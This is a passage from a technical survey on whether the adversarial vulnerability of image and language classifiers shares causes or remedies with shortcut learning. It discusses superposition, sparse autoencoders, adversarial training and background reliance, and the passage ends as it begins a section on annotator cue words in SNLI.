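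The arrangement also affects how well attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied the similarity of the arrangements by adding correlations to the input. The table gives their results for seven classes in two dimensions. A similarity of 1 means two networks have the same pattern of overlaps.

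| Which classes' inputs tend to be active together | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.23 | 18% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 32% |
| Neighbours on a circle | 0.88 | 94% |

Shi and colleagues give a range of transfer rates from 5% to 98% for the revised version of the paper. On the feature account, adversarial examples transfer because networks share features, but transfer varied this much even though these networks learned the same class features in every condition. Sharing features is therefore not always enough, and networks may also have to arrange them similarly. Adversarial examples that fool only one network might exploit an arrangement peculiar to that network, but this is a conjecture.

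Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their counterexample is a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a third whole number. The network converts the numbers into sines and cosines and stores these at right angles, which avoids superposition. Attacks still succeeded by distorting those waves. For the sum 0 + 0, a perturbation the researchers worked out by hand, without gradients, needed a length of 0.22 to succeed, compared with 0.17 for PGD. None of the attacks transferred to networks that used different frequencies.

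### Evidence from image networks

Real networks are harder to test because nobody has a list of their features. Stevinson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by treating the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as the features. They trained a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches) with a narrow layer just before the output. In the table, "attacked" means PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and "corrupted" means ordinary damage such as blur, noise and simulated weather.

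| Dimensions for ten classes | Unaltered | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The overlaps in the narrow layer predicted an attack's effects on the uninvolved classes better when the layer had fewer dimensions. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. A residual network and a third design showed similar trends.

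They also point out that accuracy on corrupted pictures rises and falls with accuracy on unaltered ones while accuracy under attack does not, and conclude that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But the same column is hard to reconcile with the superposition account, because a layer with ten dimensions has room for ten classes at right angles, and the network was still almost defenceless. With ten dimensions, its accuracy under attack was 15% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 20% with two dimensions. In an earlier version of the experiment, where they added the narrow layer to a transformer they had already trained, this percentage did fall as the layer narrowed. Overlap between the classes evidently shapes the attacks on these networks, but removing most of it from the last layer doesn't make them robust. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible.

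Gorton and Lewis studied earlier layers with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one of the original network's features. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, that differed in how large a perturbation they had learned to resist. When the autoencoders could use the same number of directions per input, they rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a network with fewer features gives the autoencoder less to model.

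Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. At the last stage of the network, an unaltered picture activated 126 on average and a PGD example 351, though a single-step attack activated only 128. Interference predicts an increase like the one under PGD, but an attack that added many small but genuine signs of another class might also cause it.

Reconstruction error is also an indirect measure of superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing except reduced superposition that would lower the error, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues report that Bereska and colleagues (2025) got a different result with another measure. They estimated the number of features in use from how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary, and found that this number can rise as a network becomes more robust.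 Since no one has a way of changing superposition directly in a network like ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could show only that robustness affects their measure, not that superposition affects robustness. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

### Interference or useful features?

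Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. The toy results also fit a simpler explanation. A network that represents more features gives an attacker more useful features to alter, so vulnerability would rise with the number of features per dimension even if overlap itself did no harm. The comparison of eight classes in two dimensions with ten classes in five is evidence against this simpler explanation, but only in one artificial task. The ResNet18 experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

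Critics have also tried to draw a prediction about network shape from superposition. If narrow layers pack features more tightly, deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of weights. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. But it isn't clear that superposition predicts that deep, narrow networks are easier to fool. A deep network can spread its features over more layers, and two networks that learn the same features with the same number of units might have about the same amount of superposition.

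Networks can learn to recognise real horses from pictures with wrong-looking labels, which is the hardest result for a pure interference account to explain. Gorton and Lewis explain it by proposing that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits". Stevinson and colleagues object more generally that the feature account treats fragile patterns as fixed properties of the data, when they may also depend on how a network encodes the data.

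In the worked example, if the attacker may also change the target's own input, the best perturbation of length 1 moves the reading by 2.24. Only 0.45 of this comes from the target's own input, and the rest comes from the 400 features that overlap with it in this network. If those 400 features have nothing to do with horses, learning to associate them with "horse" would not help a new network recognize real horses. It could learn to do so only from the small signal in the target's own input, or from any of the 400 that do occur with horses in real pictures. In both cases the new network learns from useful features, and superposition would explain why such small amounts of them were enough to fool the first network.

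### Which features overlap

A network can suffer from interference without having learned any shortcut. Suppose it recognises cows by their shape, whatever the background, but stores shape in a direction that overlaps with those of hundreds of other features. An attacker can then use the overlap to corrupt the network's representation of shape, the feature its designers wanted it to use. Conversely, a classifier can learn a shortcut without interference, giving all its weight to grass even when the layer has room to store every feature at right angles to the others.

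Superposition also doesn't explain why a network would rely on the grass. Theories about this concern the order in which a network learns features during training. For example, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies an intended rule that depends on whether two inputs agree. When a spurious feature predicts the label in a simple linear way, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn this rule is no longer enough.

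One plausible link between superposition and shortcuts is that correlations in the data influence which features overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. The network gave words that often occur together overlapping directions, so that the presence of "December" contributed to its output for "Christmas". This kind of interference helps as long as the words keep occurring together.

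In the linear case, suppose the direction of feature $i$ no longer has length 1, so the feature contributes only $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$ to its own reading. If the correlations are regular enough to fit into the layer, interference from the other features adds exactly the missing $(1-\|w_i\|^2)f_i$. With $\|w_i\|^2=0.3$, a word has a reading of 1 when it occurs with the words it usually appears with, and 0.7 of that comes from those words. On its own, the word has a reading of 0.3, which a threshold could easily remove.

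Something like this happened to "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network reconstructed these words fairly well in new passages, accounting for more than half of their variance, but it hardly responded to one of the words presented alone. In 81% of the new passages containing "Beatles", the context improved the reconstruction.

This failure closely resembles that of the network that fails to recognize a cow on a beach. The word is in the input, but the network fails to detect it because its usual context is missing. The result still falls short of demonstrating that superposition causes shortcuts, because a single word with no context is an extreme test and the task was copying rather than classification. Prieto and colleagues mention only in a footnote that interference will match the signal less well when the correlations change.

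The effect of correlations also depends on the task. In Stevinson and colleagues' classification experiments, networks arranged classes that were often active together so that they interfered as little as possible. Prieto and colleagues found the helpful kind of overlap mainly in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If this overlap contributes to shortcuts, widening the layer or reducing the penalty should make a network less dependent on context.

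The transformer experiment's results on corrupted pictures are the closest to a direct test in images. The network kept between 85% and 87% of its accuracy on these pictures at every width, so representing ten classes in two dimensions did not make it more sensitive to this kind of distribution shift. But blur and noise do not replace a picture's background, so these results don't show whether the network relies on the background as a shortcut. A better test would vary the width of a layer in a network that recognises birds, and measure its accuracy both on birds with the wrong backgrounds and under adversarial attack.

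### Finding spurious features with sparse autoencoders

Whatever its role in causing shortcuts, superposition makes them harder to find, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained them on CLIP's image encoder and found features for land and water backgrounds, blond hair and writing in the picture. Suppressing selected features improved CLIP's performance on birds with misleading backgrounds, on celebrity portraits and on *typographic attacks*, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

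Small perturbations have been harder to correct than typographic attacks, which are visible. Stevinson and colleagues took pictures that CLIP misclassified only after an attack, and replaced its activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. At three earlier layers, this restored the right answer for only 1% or 2% of the attacked pictures. At the last layer it restored 11%, but also lowered accuracy on the unaltered pictures from 100% to 86%. The comparison with Joseph and colleagues is not quite fair, since Stevinson and colleagues rebuilt all the activations and did not look for particular entries to suppress. But an attack that slightly changes hundreds of features would not have a few obvious entries to suppress, whereas a background does.

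Removing spurious features is also a standard test of sparse autoencoders for language models. In a version described in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a classifier has to identify people's professions from short biographies, but its training data contain, say, only male professors and female nurses. Researchers find the dictionary entries that best predict gender, switch them off, and check whether the classifier now relies on profession. The result depends on the autoencoder's training method. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new method beat the standard one throughout on a small language model, but on a larger model the standard method was slightly better when few entries were active at once.

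Passing this test shows that a network represents the spurious feature separately enough for someone to remove it, but not that superposition made the network rely on that feature. A network that stored gender and profession at right angles could pass just as well.

Shortcuts are also a difficult case for the method. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that an autoencoder allowed too few active entries mixes correlated features, even when the network stores them at right angles. A spurious feature is correlated with the core feature it accompanies, so the autoencoder may merge the two. Switching off the merged entry would then remove some of the evidence the classifier should use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about dictionaries built from data in which gender and profession are correlated. An entry that links the two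 may behave differently in data where they aren't correlated, so a repair based on it could fail under the same shift that exposes the shortcut.

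## Does protecting a model from small perturbations cure its shortcuts?

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist small perturbations, usually rely more on backgrounds, such as the grass behind a cow, than ordinary networks do. This is the opposite of what we would expect if brittleness and shortcut learning had a common remedy. Moayeri and colleagues also worked out why this might happen, using a model simple enough for an exact formula.

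### Why an attack can favour spurious features

In this model, a program predicts a number $Y$ instead of a class. The input $X$ is a list of jointly Gaussian features. $Y$ is a weighted sum of the core features plus a little noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but are not part of that sum. The program's prediction is $\langle X,\theta\rangle$, the sum of all the features weighted by $\theta$. The ideal weights $\theta^{opt}$ are zero for every spurious feature.

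An attacker who adds a perturbation δ changes the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$. The largest possible change is $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where the meaning of $\|\theta\|_q$ depends on how the budget ε limits the perturbation:

- Under an ℓ2 budget, it is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares.
- Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the weights' sizes, because the attacker can move every feature by ε at once.
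- Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total of all the changes, it is the size of the largest weight, because the attacker does best by spending everything there.

The attacker can always push the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. The worst error on an example is therefore $|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. Squaring this and averaging over all examples gives the adversarial loss

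$$L=c_2\sigma^2+\big(c_1\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2=1-c_1^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, and $c_1$, about 0.80, is the average size of a Gaussian error divided by its standard deviation. When ε is zero, the loss is just $\sigma^2$, and the ideal weights give the lowest loss. When ε is large, keeping $\|\theta\|_q$ small matters more, and spreading the weight over more features can do that.

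Suppose a core feature has a standard deviation of 1, and $Y$ equals this feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A spurious feature has the same standard deviation as the core feature and a correlation of 0.9 with it. The model can put all its weight on the core feature, (1, 0), or split it equally between the two, (0.5, 0.5). The equal split gives an average squared error of $0.5^2\times(1+1-2\times0.9)+0.1^2=0.06$. The table gives the loss in several situations, with ε = 1 for each attack.

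| Situation | Core feature only | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| ℓ2 attack | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| ℓ1 attack | 1.17 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 1.17 | 1.45 |
| No attack, features no longer correlated | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, sharing weight between the features works better because the weights (0.5, 0.5) have a length of only 0.71, so the attacker can move the prediction by 0.71 instead of 1. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the weights add up to 1 either way, so sharing makes the predictions less accurate without adding any protection. In the last row, where the spurious feature no longer goes with the core one, the model that shares weight does far worse, even without an attack.

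An attack with ε = 1 is severe, since it can move the core feature by a whole standard deviation. Under this attack, a model that always answered zero would have a loss of 1.01, which is lower than that of a model relying on the core feature alone. But the shared weights also do better than the core feature alone under weaker ℓ2 attacks, once ε exceeds about 0.45.

The ℓ∞ result depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 0.17 makes the same contribution to the prediction. The weights then add up to 0.67, the loss under attack falls from 1.45 to 0.77, and sharing weight between the features is again the better choice. Moayeri and colleagues therefore predict that ℓ1 and ℓ2 training will generally increase reliance on spurious features, but that ℓ∞ training will do so only when the spurious features are larger in scale than the core ones.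 This may often be true of backgrounds, which fill much of a picture.

They confirmed the pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. They also describe it as a game between the program and an attacker. If the program uses only core features, the attacker concentrates on those, which makes the untouched spurious features more reliable by comparison. If it uses only spurious features, the opposite happens, so it ends up using both. With a large ℓ1 budget, the share of the squared weights on spurious features levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, which means the program had in effect stopped distinguishing between the two kinds.

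The model assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is roughly true of an animal and its background, but not of an object and its colour. The model also leaves out the effects of limited training data.

### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on photographs, using twenty adversarially trained networks that other researchers had published. All had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Ten had 18 layers and ten had 50. Within each group, five had trained against ℓ2 attacks and five against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing strength.

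Two of the tests use composite pictures. ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, includes one set of pictures with each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and a second set with backgrounds from random classes. The *background gap* is the accuracy on the first set minus the accuracy on the second. Waterbirds shows land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Its gap is the accuracy on matching backgrounds minus the accuracy on mismatched ones. The table shows how many adversarially trained networks have a larger gap than ordinary ones.

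| Test | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The difference can be large. On ImageNet-9, an ordinary 50-layer network lost 9.7% of its accuracy when tested with random backgrounds, while the network with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9%. These two networks are an extreme pair, however. The second was right on only 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 75.8% for the first, and a network that is worse at recognising objects may rely on the background for that reason alone. The Waterbirds result is similarly ambiguous. The researchers retrained only the last layer to keep the networks robust, so a large gap could mean that the earlier layers supplied poor information about birds.

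The researchers also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much each reduced accuracy. On RIVAL10, a ten-class collection, stronger adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background, whichever norm limited the attack. On a collection with all 1,000 classes, only ℓ2 training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that with so many classes, a small change to a background is enough to make it typical of another class. The background's scale would then be small, and the theory would predict that ℓ∞ training has no effect. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and didn't measure the scales.

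Another test, ObjectNet, uses photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, with no composite pictures or added noise. ImageNet-C adds damage such as noise and blur to ImageNet pictures, affecting the object and the background alike. Because adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on each test by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This ratio was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but it was lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet.

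They conclude that adversarial training does harm specifically when spurious correlations break. The ObjectNet results alone cannot establish this, because viewing an object from an odd angle also changes its outline. Comparing ratios also assumes that accuracy on a hard test normally falls in proportion to accuracy on an easy one, which may not be true. The composite pictures are better evidence about backgrounds. With ℓ2 training, nearly all the results on these pictures agree with each other, and results for five other network designs agreed too.

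The evidence on ℓ∞ training is mixed. Some wider ℓ∞-trained networks relied less on backgrounds than the ordinary network did. The theory can explain why such a network might ignore a spurious feature, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why adversarial training would reduce a reliance that ordinary training produces.

### When perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, give conditions under which such a reduction should occur. They study classification with a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Each feature forms two clusters of points, and its *separability* is how far apart they are relative to their spread.

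Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes as the network does, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-stage procedure. They trained a linear classifier on the original data, used it to perturb every example once, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature carried no information.

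When bias was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations made the second classifier worse on these data. But ℓ∞ perturbations improved it when bias was severe and the core feature was easier to separate, and also when bias was moderate, over a wide range of separabilities.

A rough calculation shows why. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε moves every feature against the label by the same amount. Suppose the core clusters are centred at +1 and −1 and the spurious ones at +1.5 and −1.5. The core feature's average agreement with the label is 1. If ζ is 0.6, the spurious feature's average agreement is 1.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.3. With ε = 0.01, the attack removes 1% of the core feature's agreement and 3.3% of the spurious feature's, which favours a shift towards the core feature in the second classifier. If ζ is 0.95, the spurious feature's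 average agreement is 1.35 and the attack removes only 0.7% of it, which favours the spurious feature. An ℓ2 attack instead concentrates on the features the classifier weights most, so it damages the core feature most if that feature has the largest weight.

In a simulation, ordinary adversarial training gave results similar to the two-stage version. But all the data were synthetic, the classifiers were linear, and the perturbation budgets in the theoretical comparison were tiny relative to the distance between clusters. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to measure the separability of features in real data, so nobody can yet use their conditions to predict what adversarial training will do to a given image classifier. The mixed results for ℓ∞ training on photographs are consistent with their analysis and with many other explanations.

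### A spurious cue that helps against attacks

Moayeri and colleagues also reversed the experiment by adding a shortcut and measuring its effect on robustness. They tinted each CIFAR-10 picture red or green by raising every value in that colour channel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Red was the usual tint for five of the classes, and green was the usual tint for the other five. When the shortcut was strongest, 19 of every 20 pictures had the usual tint for their class. When it was weakest, the tint was unrelated to the class.

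They then trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked them on test pictures with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the link between tint and class. The networks' accuracy advantage over those trained with an uninformative tint was up to four times as large on attacked pictures as on unattacked ones. Making the pictures brighter or darker instead of redder or greener had a similar effect.

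The size of the cue explains the result. A change of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the usual scale of 255, eight times the customary attack budget of 8. An attacker limited to 8 steps cannot turn a red tint into a green one, so a network under attack can still rule out about half of the classes. Natural backgrounds had a comparable effect on ImageNet-9. Networks did better when trained and tested on pictures whose backgrounds matched the class, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack than without one.

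These experiments contradict the general claim that networks are brittle because they rely on spurious features, but not the narrower claim that they are brittle because they rely on *fragile* spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues say that the spurious features they studied may differ from those that other researchers blame for adversarial vulnerability. A tint or a meadow is an unreliable feature but a robust one, because a small perturbation cannot reverse it.

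### From fine detail to broad areas

Adversarial training also changes which cues a network uses within the object itself. The table gives the accuracy that Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 pictures with various kinds of damage.

| Damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
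| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog, severest level | 76.6% | 44.2% |
| Low contrast, severest level | 85.7% | 55.3% |
| Average over all kinds | 76.3% | 80.9% |

(People sometimes quote the fall from 85.7% to 55.3% as the result for fog, but it belongs to the lowest contrast. The fall in the severest fog is slightly larger.)

Adversarial training thus helps on average but makes networks much worse in fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues argue that this is because it makes a network depend less on fine detail (high frequencies), which noise and blur damage most, and more on broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies), which fog and low contrast disturb. To test this, they added noise of a fixed total size that contained only the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially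 trained network did far better.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, however, because fog evidently differs from random noise in other ways too. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on pictures with random noise that had the same mixture of frequencies as fog. This made the network more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network.

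These results show that adversarial training can replace cues that fail under some shifts with cues that fail under others. They do not show that it increases the use of shortcuts like grass, because losing contrast is different from losing a background.

Part of this change looks like progress towards the intended rule. Ordinary networks tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Researchers measure this preference with *cue-conflict* pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The score is the share of shape answers ("cat") among the answers that match either the shape or the texture. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared three standard network designs with and without adversarial training. The ordinary networks scored 25% on average, and the adversarially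 trained ones 67%.

To test whether this preference helped with unfamiliar pictures, they altered ImageNet pictures that both versions of a network had classified correctly. The table gives their results for a 50-layer network.

| Alteration | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and other damage | 56.9% | 48.8% |
| Picture cut into squares and rearranged | 58.0% | 34.5% |
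| Texture replaced at random | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Reduced to black and white areas | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouette only | 4.0% | 22.3% |

Adversarial training improved the network's accuracy when texture was removed and lowered it when shape was removed. The other two designs mostly followed this pattern, but adversarial training improved the shallowest network's accuracy on damaged pictures and slightly lowered another network's accuracy when the texture was replaced.

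In the adversarially trained networks, Chen and colleagues found that the filters in the early layers had mostly become smoother, which blocks pixel-level noise, and that individual units tended to respond to simpler patterns, such as colours and plain textures. They did not find units that specialised in shapes. This is some evidence against the idea that a preference for simple features makes networks brittle, although "simple" here describes the patterns that activate a unit rather than the rule that separates the classes.

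A network can prefer shape and still rely more on backgrounds. Outlines and scenes are both large-scale structures, which a small perturbation cannot easily alter. Cue-conflict tests measure only whether a network favors an object's shape or its texture, not how much it relies on the background. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports evidence for this reading by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks with networks whose training imitates the development of human vision. The developmentally trained networks preferred shape more strongly than the adversarially trained ones and grouped pictures by the object's abstract shape, while the other two kinds grouped them mainly by scene.

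### Does removing a shortcut make a network robust?

The test can also be run in the other direction, by checking whether methods designed to cure shortcuts also protect a network from small perturbations. Delzer and Bender (2026) compare several of the many such methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, including one that retrains the last layer on a balanced set of pictures and another that lowers the loss on whichever group the network handles worst. Like Delzer and Bender, researchers usually judge these methods by how well the network generalises to the groups for which the shortcut fails. Measurements of how well it resists small perturbations are much harder to find.

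The search is harder because "adversarial training" has another meaning in work on shortcuts, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains. There, it means training two parts of a network against each other, without perturbing the images. One part extracts features, and the other is a classifier that uses them to predict the shortcut, such as the hospital an X-ray came from. The first part learns to make this prediction impossible while keeping the information needed for the diagnosis.

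The most useful measurements concern texture. Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 networks with the same 50-layer design but different training in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). The table gives the shape preference of nine of these networks and their ImageNet accuracy with and without a PGD attack. A shape preference of 1 means that the network always chooses shape over texture.

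| Training | Shape preference | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Only pictures with randomly replaced textures | 0.81 | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| Conflicting pictures, labelled by texture | 0.20 | 75.3% | 16.8% |
| Conflicting pictures, labelled by shape | 0.28 | 76.2% | 25.2% |
| Conflicting pictures, labelled by both | 0.26 | 76.9% | 26.0% |
| Pictures with added noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 48.3% |
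| A newer general-purpose recipe | 0.17 | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 52.6% |

The network with the strongest shape preference, which had never seen a picture with its natural texture, was easier to fool than the ordinary network. The newer recipe made a network more than twice as robust as the ordinary one, but that network preferred texture slightly more. Gavrikov and Keuper found no reliable relation between shape preference and accuracy under attack among all the networks without adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore tends to make networks prefer shape, but teaching them to prefer shape by other means does not make them robust.

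The rows with conflicting pictures are the best evidence for some benefit. They use a method from *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020), which creates pictures such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. Labelling that picture "lemon" teaches the network to use texture, and labelling it "chimpanzee" teaches it to use shape. Switching from texture labels to shape labels raised accuracy under attack from 16.8% to 25.2%. This improvement is real but small compared with what adversarial training achieves. The attack was also very weak, with a perturbation budget of only 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual one. Each step was four times as large as the whole budget, so the search was crude. At the usual budget, the networks without adversarial training would probably all fail almost completely.

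*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that training on pictures with replaced textures helps against ordinary image damage such as noise and blur, but that the resulting preference for shape is mostly a by-product. The variety of the training pictures explains the improvement better than the preference for shape does.

The evidence on backgrounds is thinner but somewhat more favourable. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, started from a form of adversarial training that also uses *inverse* adversarial examples, pictures altered to make the network more confident in the correct answer. They found that these examples drew the network's attention to the background. Their remedy subtracts the network's scores for the background alone from its scores for the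 whole picture, and trains the network to match the result. It also discourages any remaining overlap between the two sets of scores.

On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, reducing the influence of the background raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.2% to 41.7%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 62.6% to 65.9%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose by about one percentage point. This therefore seems compatible with robustness and may help a little. But the method defines the background as the parts of the picture that receive little of the network's attention, which need not be the scenery behind the object. Both networks also had adversarial training, so the comparison cannot show that removing shortcuts alone protects a network.

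*Top-GAP* (2024) comes closer to such a test. Without adversarial training, its method builds an expected object size into the network so that the network uses less of the background. In some experiments, the resulting networks were far more robust than standard ones and nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones. They also withstood an attack that does not use gradients, so their robustness did not come merely from uninformative gradients. On ImageNet, though, the gain was small. The method also changes how the network combines evidence from different parts of a picture, which could make it harder to attack even if it had not been relying on the background.

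The strongest positive result still comes from spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs that improved both robustness to PGD and accuracy where a shortcut failed. But it was designed to counter gradient starvation rather than a particular shortcut.

Methods against shortcuts can also make a network more vulnerable to a different kind of attack, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. Many of these methods have no labels showing which training pictures lack the shortcut, so they give more weight to pictures that are difficult for the network. Planted examples are often difficult too. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that the extra weight could raise the success rate of such an attack from 0% to over 97%. Defences that remove suspicious examples also removed pictures from the groups that the network most needed to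 learn about, in one case lowering accuracy on those groups from 55% to 41%. These attacks exploit the training data, so they are not evidence about small perturbations at test time, but they are another case in which a remedy for one weakness makes another worse.

### A missing remedy and a possible common cause

All of these experiments most directly address whether the two failures share a remedy. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks is fairly clearly not a remedy for reliance on backgrounds. For training against ℓ∞ attacks, the result depends on the data. Removing shortcuts seems to give at most modest protection against adversarial attacks in most tests.

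We can infer less from these results about whether adversarial vulnerability and shortcut learning share a cause. In the model of Moayeri and colleagues, the ideal weights ignore the spurious feature unless an adversary attacks the core one. Adversarial training can therefore create a shortcut through its own mechanism, regardless of what originally made networks brittle or prone to shortcuts.

Adversarial training's failure to cure shortcuts is evidence only against causes that the training removes, and it does not seem to remove the preference for simple features. Networks trained adversarially on images of digits above photographs still used only the digit, so simplicity bias could still cause shortcuts in networks that the training has made less brittle. The failure is stronger evidence against superposition, the overlap between features, because adversarially trained networks appear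 to have less of it. If superposition were a major reason for relying on backgrounds, these networks should rely on them less, but those trained against ℓ2 perturbations rely on them more. This comparison is indirect, since no one has measured superposition and background reliance in the same networks.

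## Do the two failures coincide in language models?

When a perturbed photograph fools a model, researchers usually can't tell whether the perturbation imitates a cue from the training data, because they can't name the pattern. The comparison is easier in text. An attacker changes words or characters, which anyone can read, and a program can count how often each word occurs with each label in the training set. If adversarial vulnerability and shortcut learning coincide, an automated attack should pick out the same words that the model uses as shortcuts.

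### What counts as a small change

The definition of an adversarial example first needs adjusting for text. A pixel value can change slightly without anyone noticing, but words are discrete, so a word such as "not" can't be changed by a similarly small amount. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that readers can see any change to a text, and that changing one word can alter the meaning so much that the original label is no longer correct.

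*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes two substitutes for an invisible change. One limits how many characters differ, as in a typing error. The other requires the new text to keep the original meaning, however many words differ. A perturbation budget is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, and preserving meaning comes closer to this but does not guarantee it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which preserves a passage's meaning but changes its label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that meaning is also expensive to check by hand, so researchers mostly rely on automatic proxies.

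This adjustment makes the two failures overlap more by definition. A small perturbation to a photograph cannot remove the grass that a classifier relies on. In text, however, a writer can often add or remove a cue word without changing the meaning, so an attacker can exploit a shortcut based on that word.

### Cue words left by annotators

The best-studied cue words come from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

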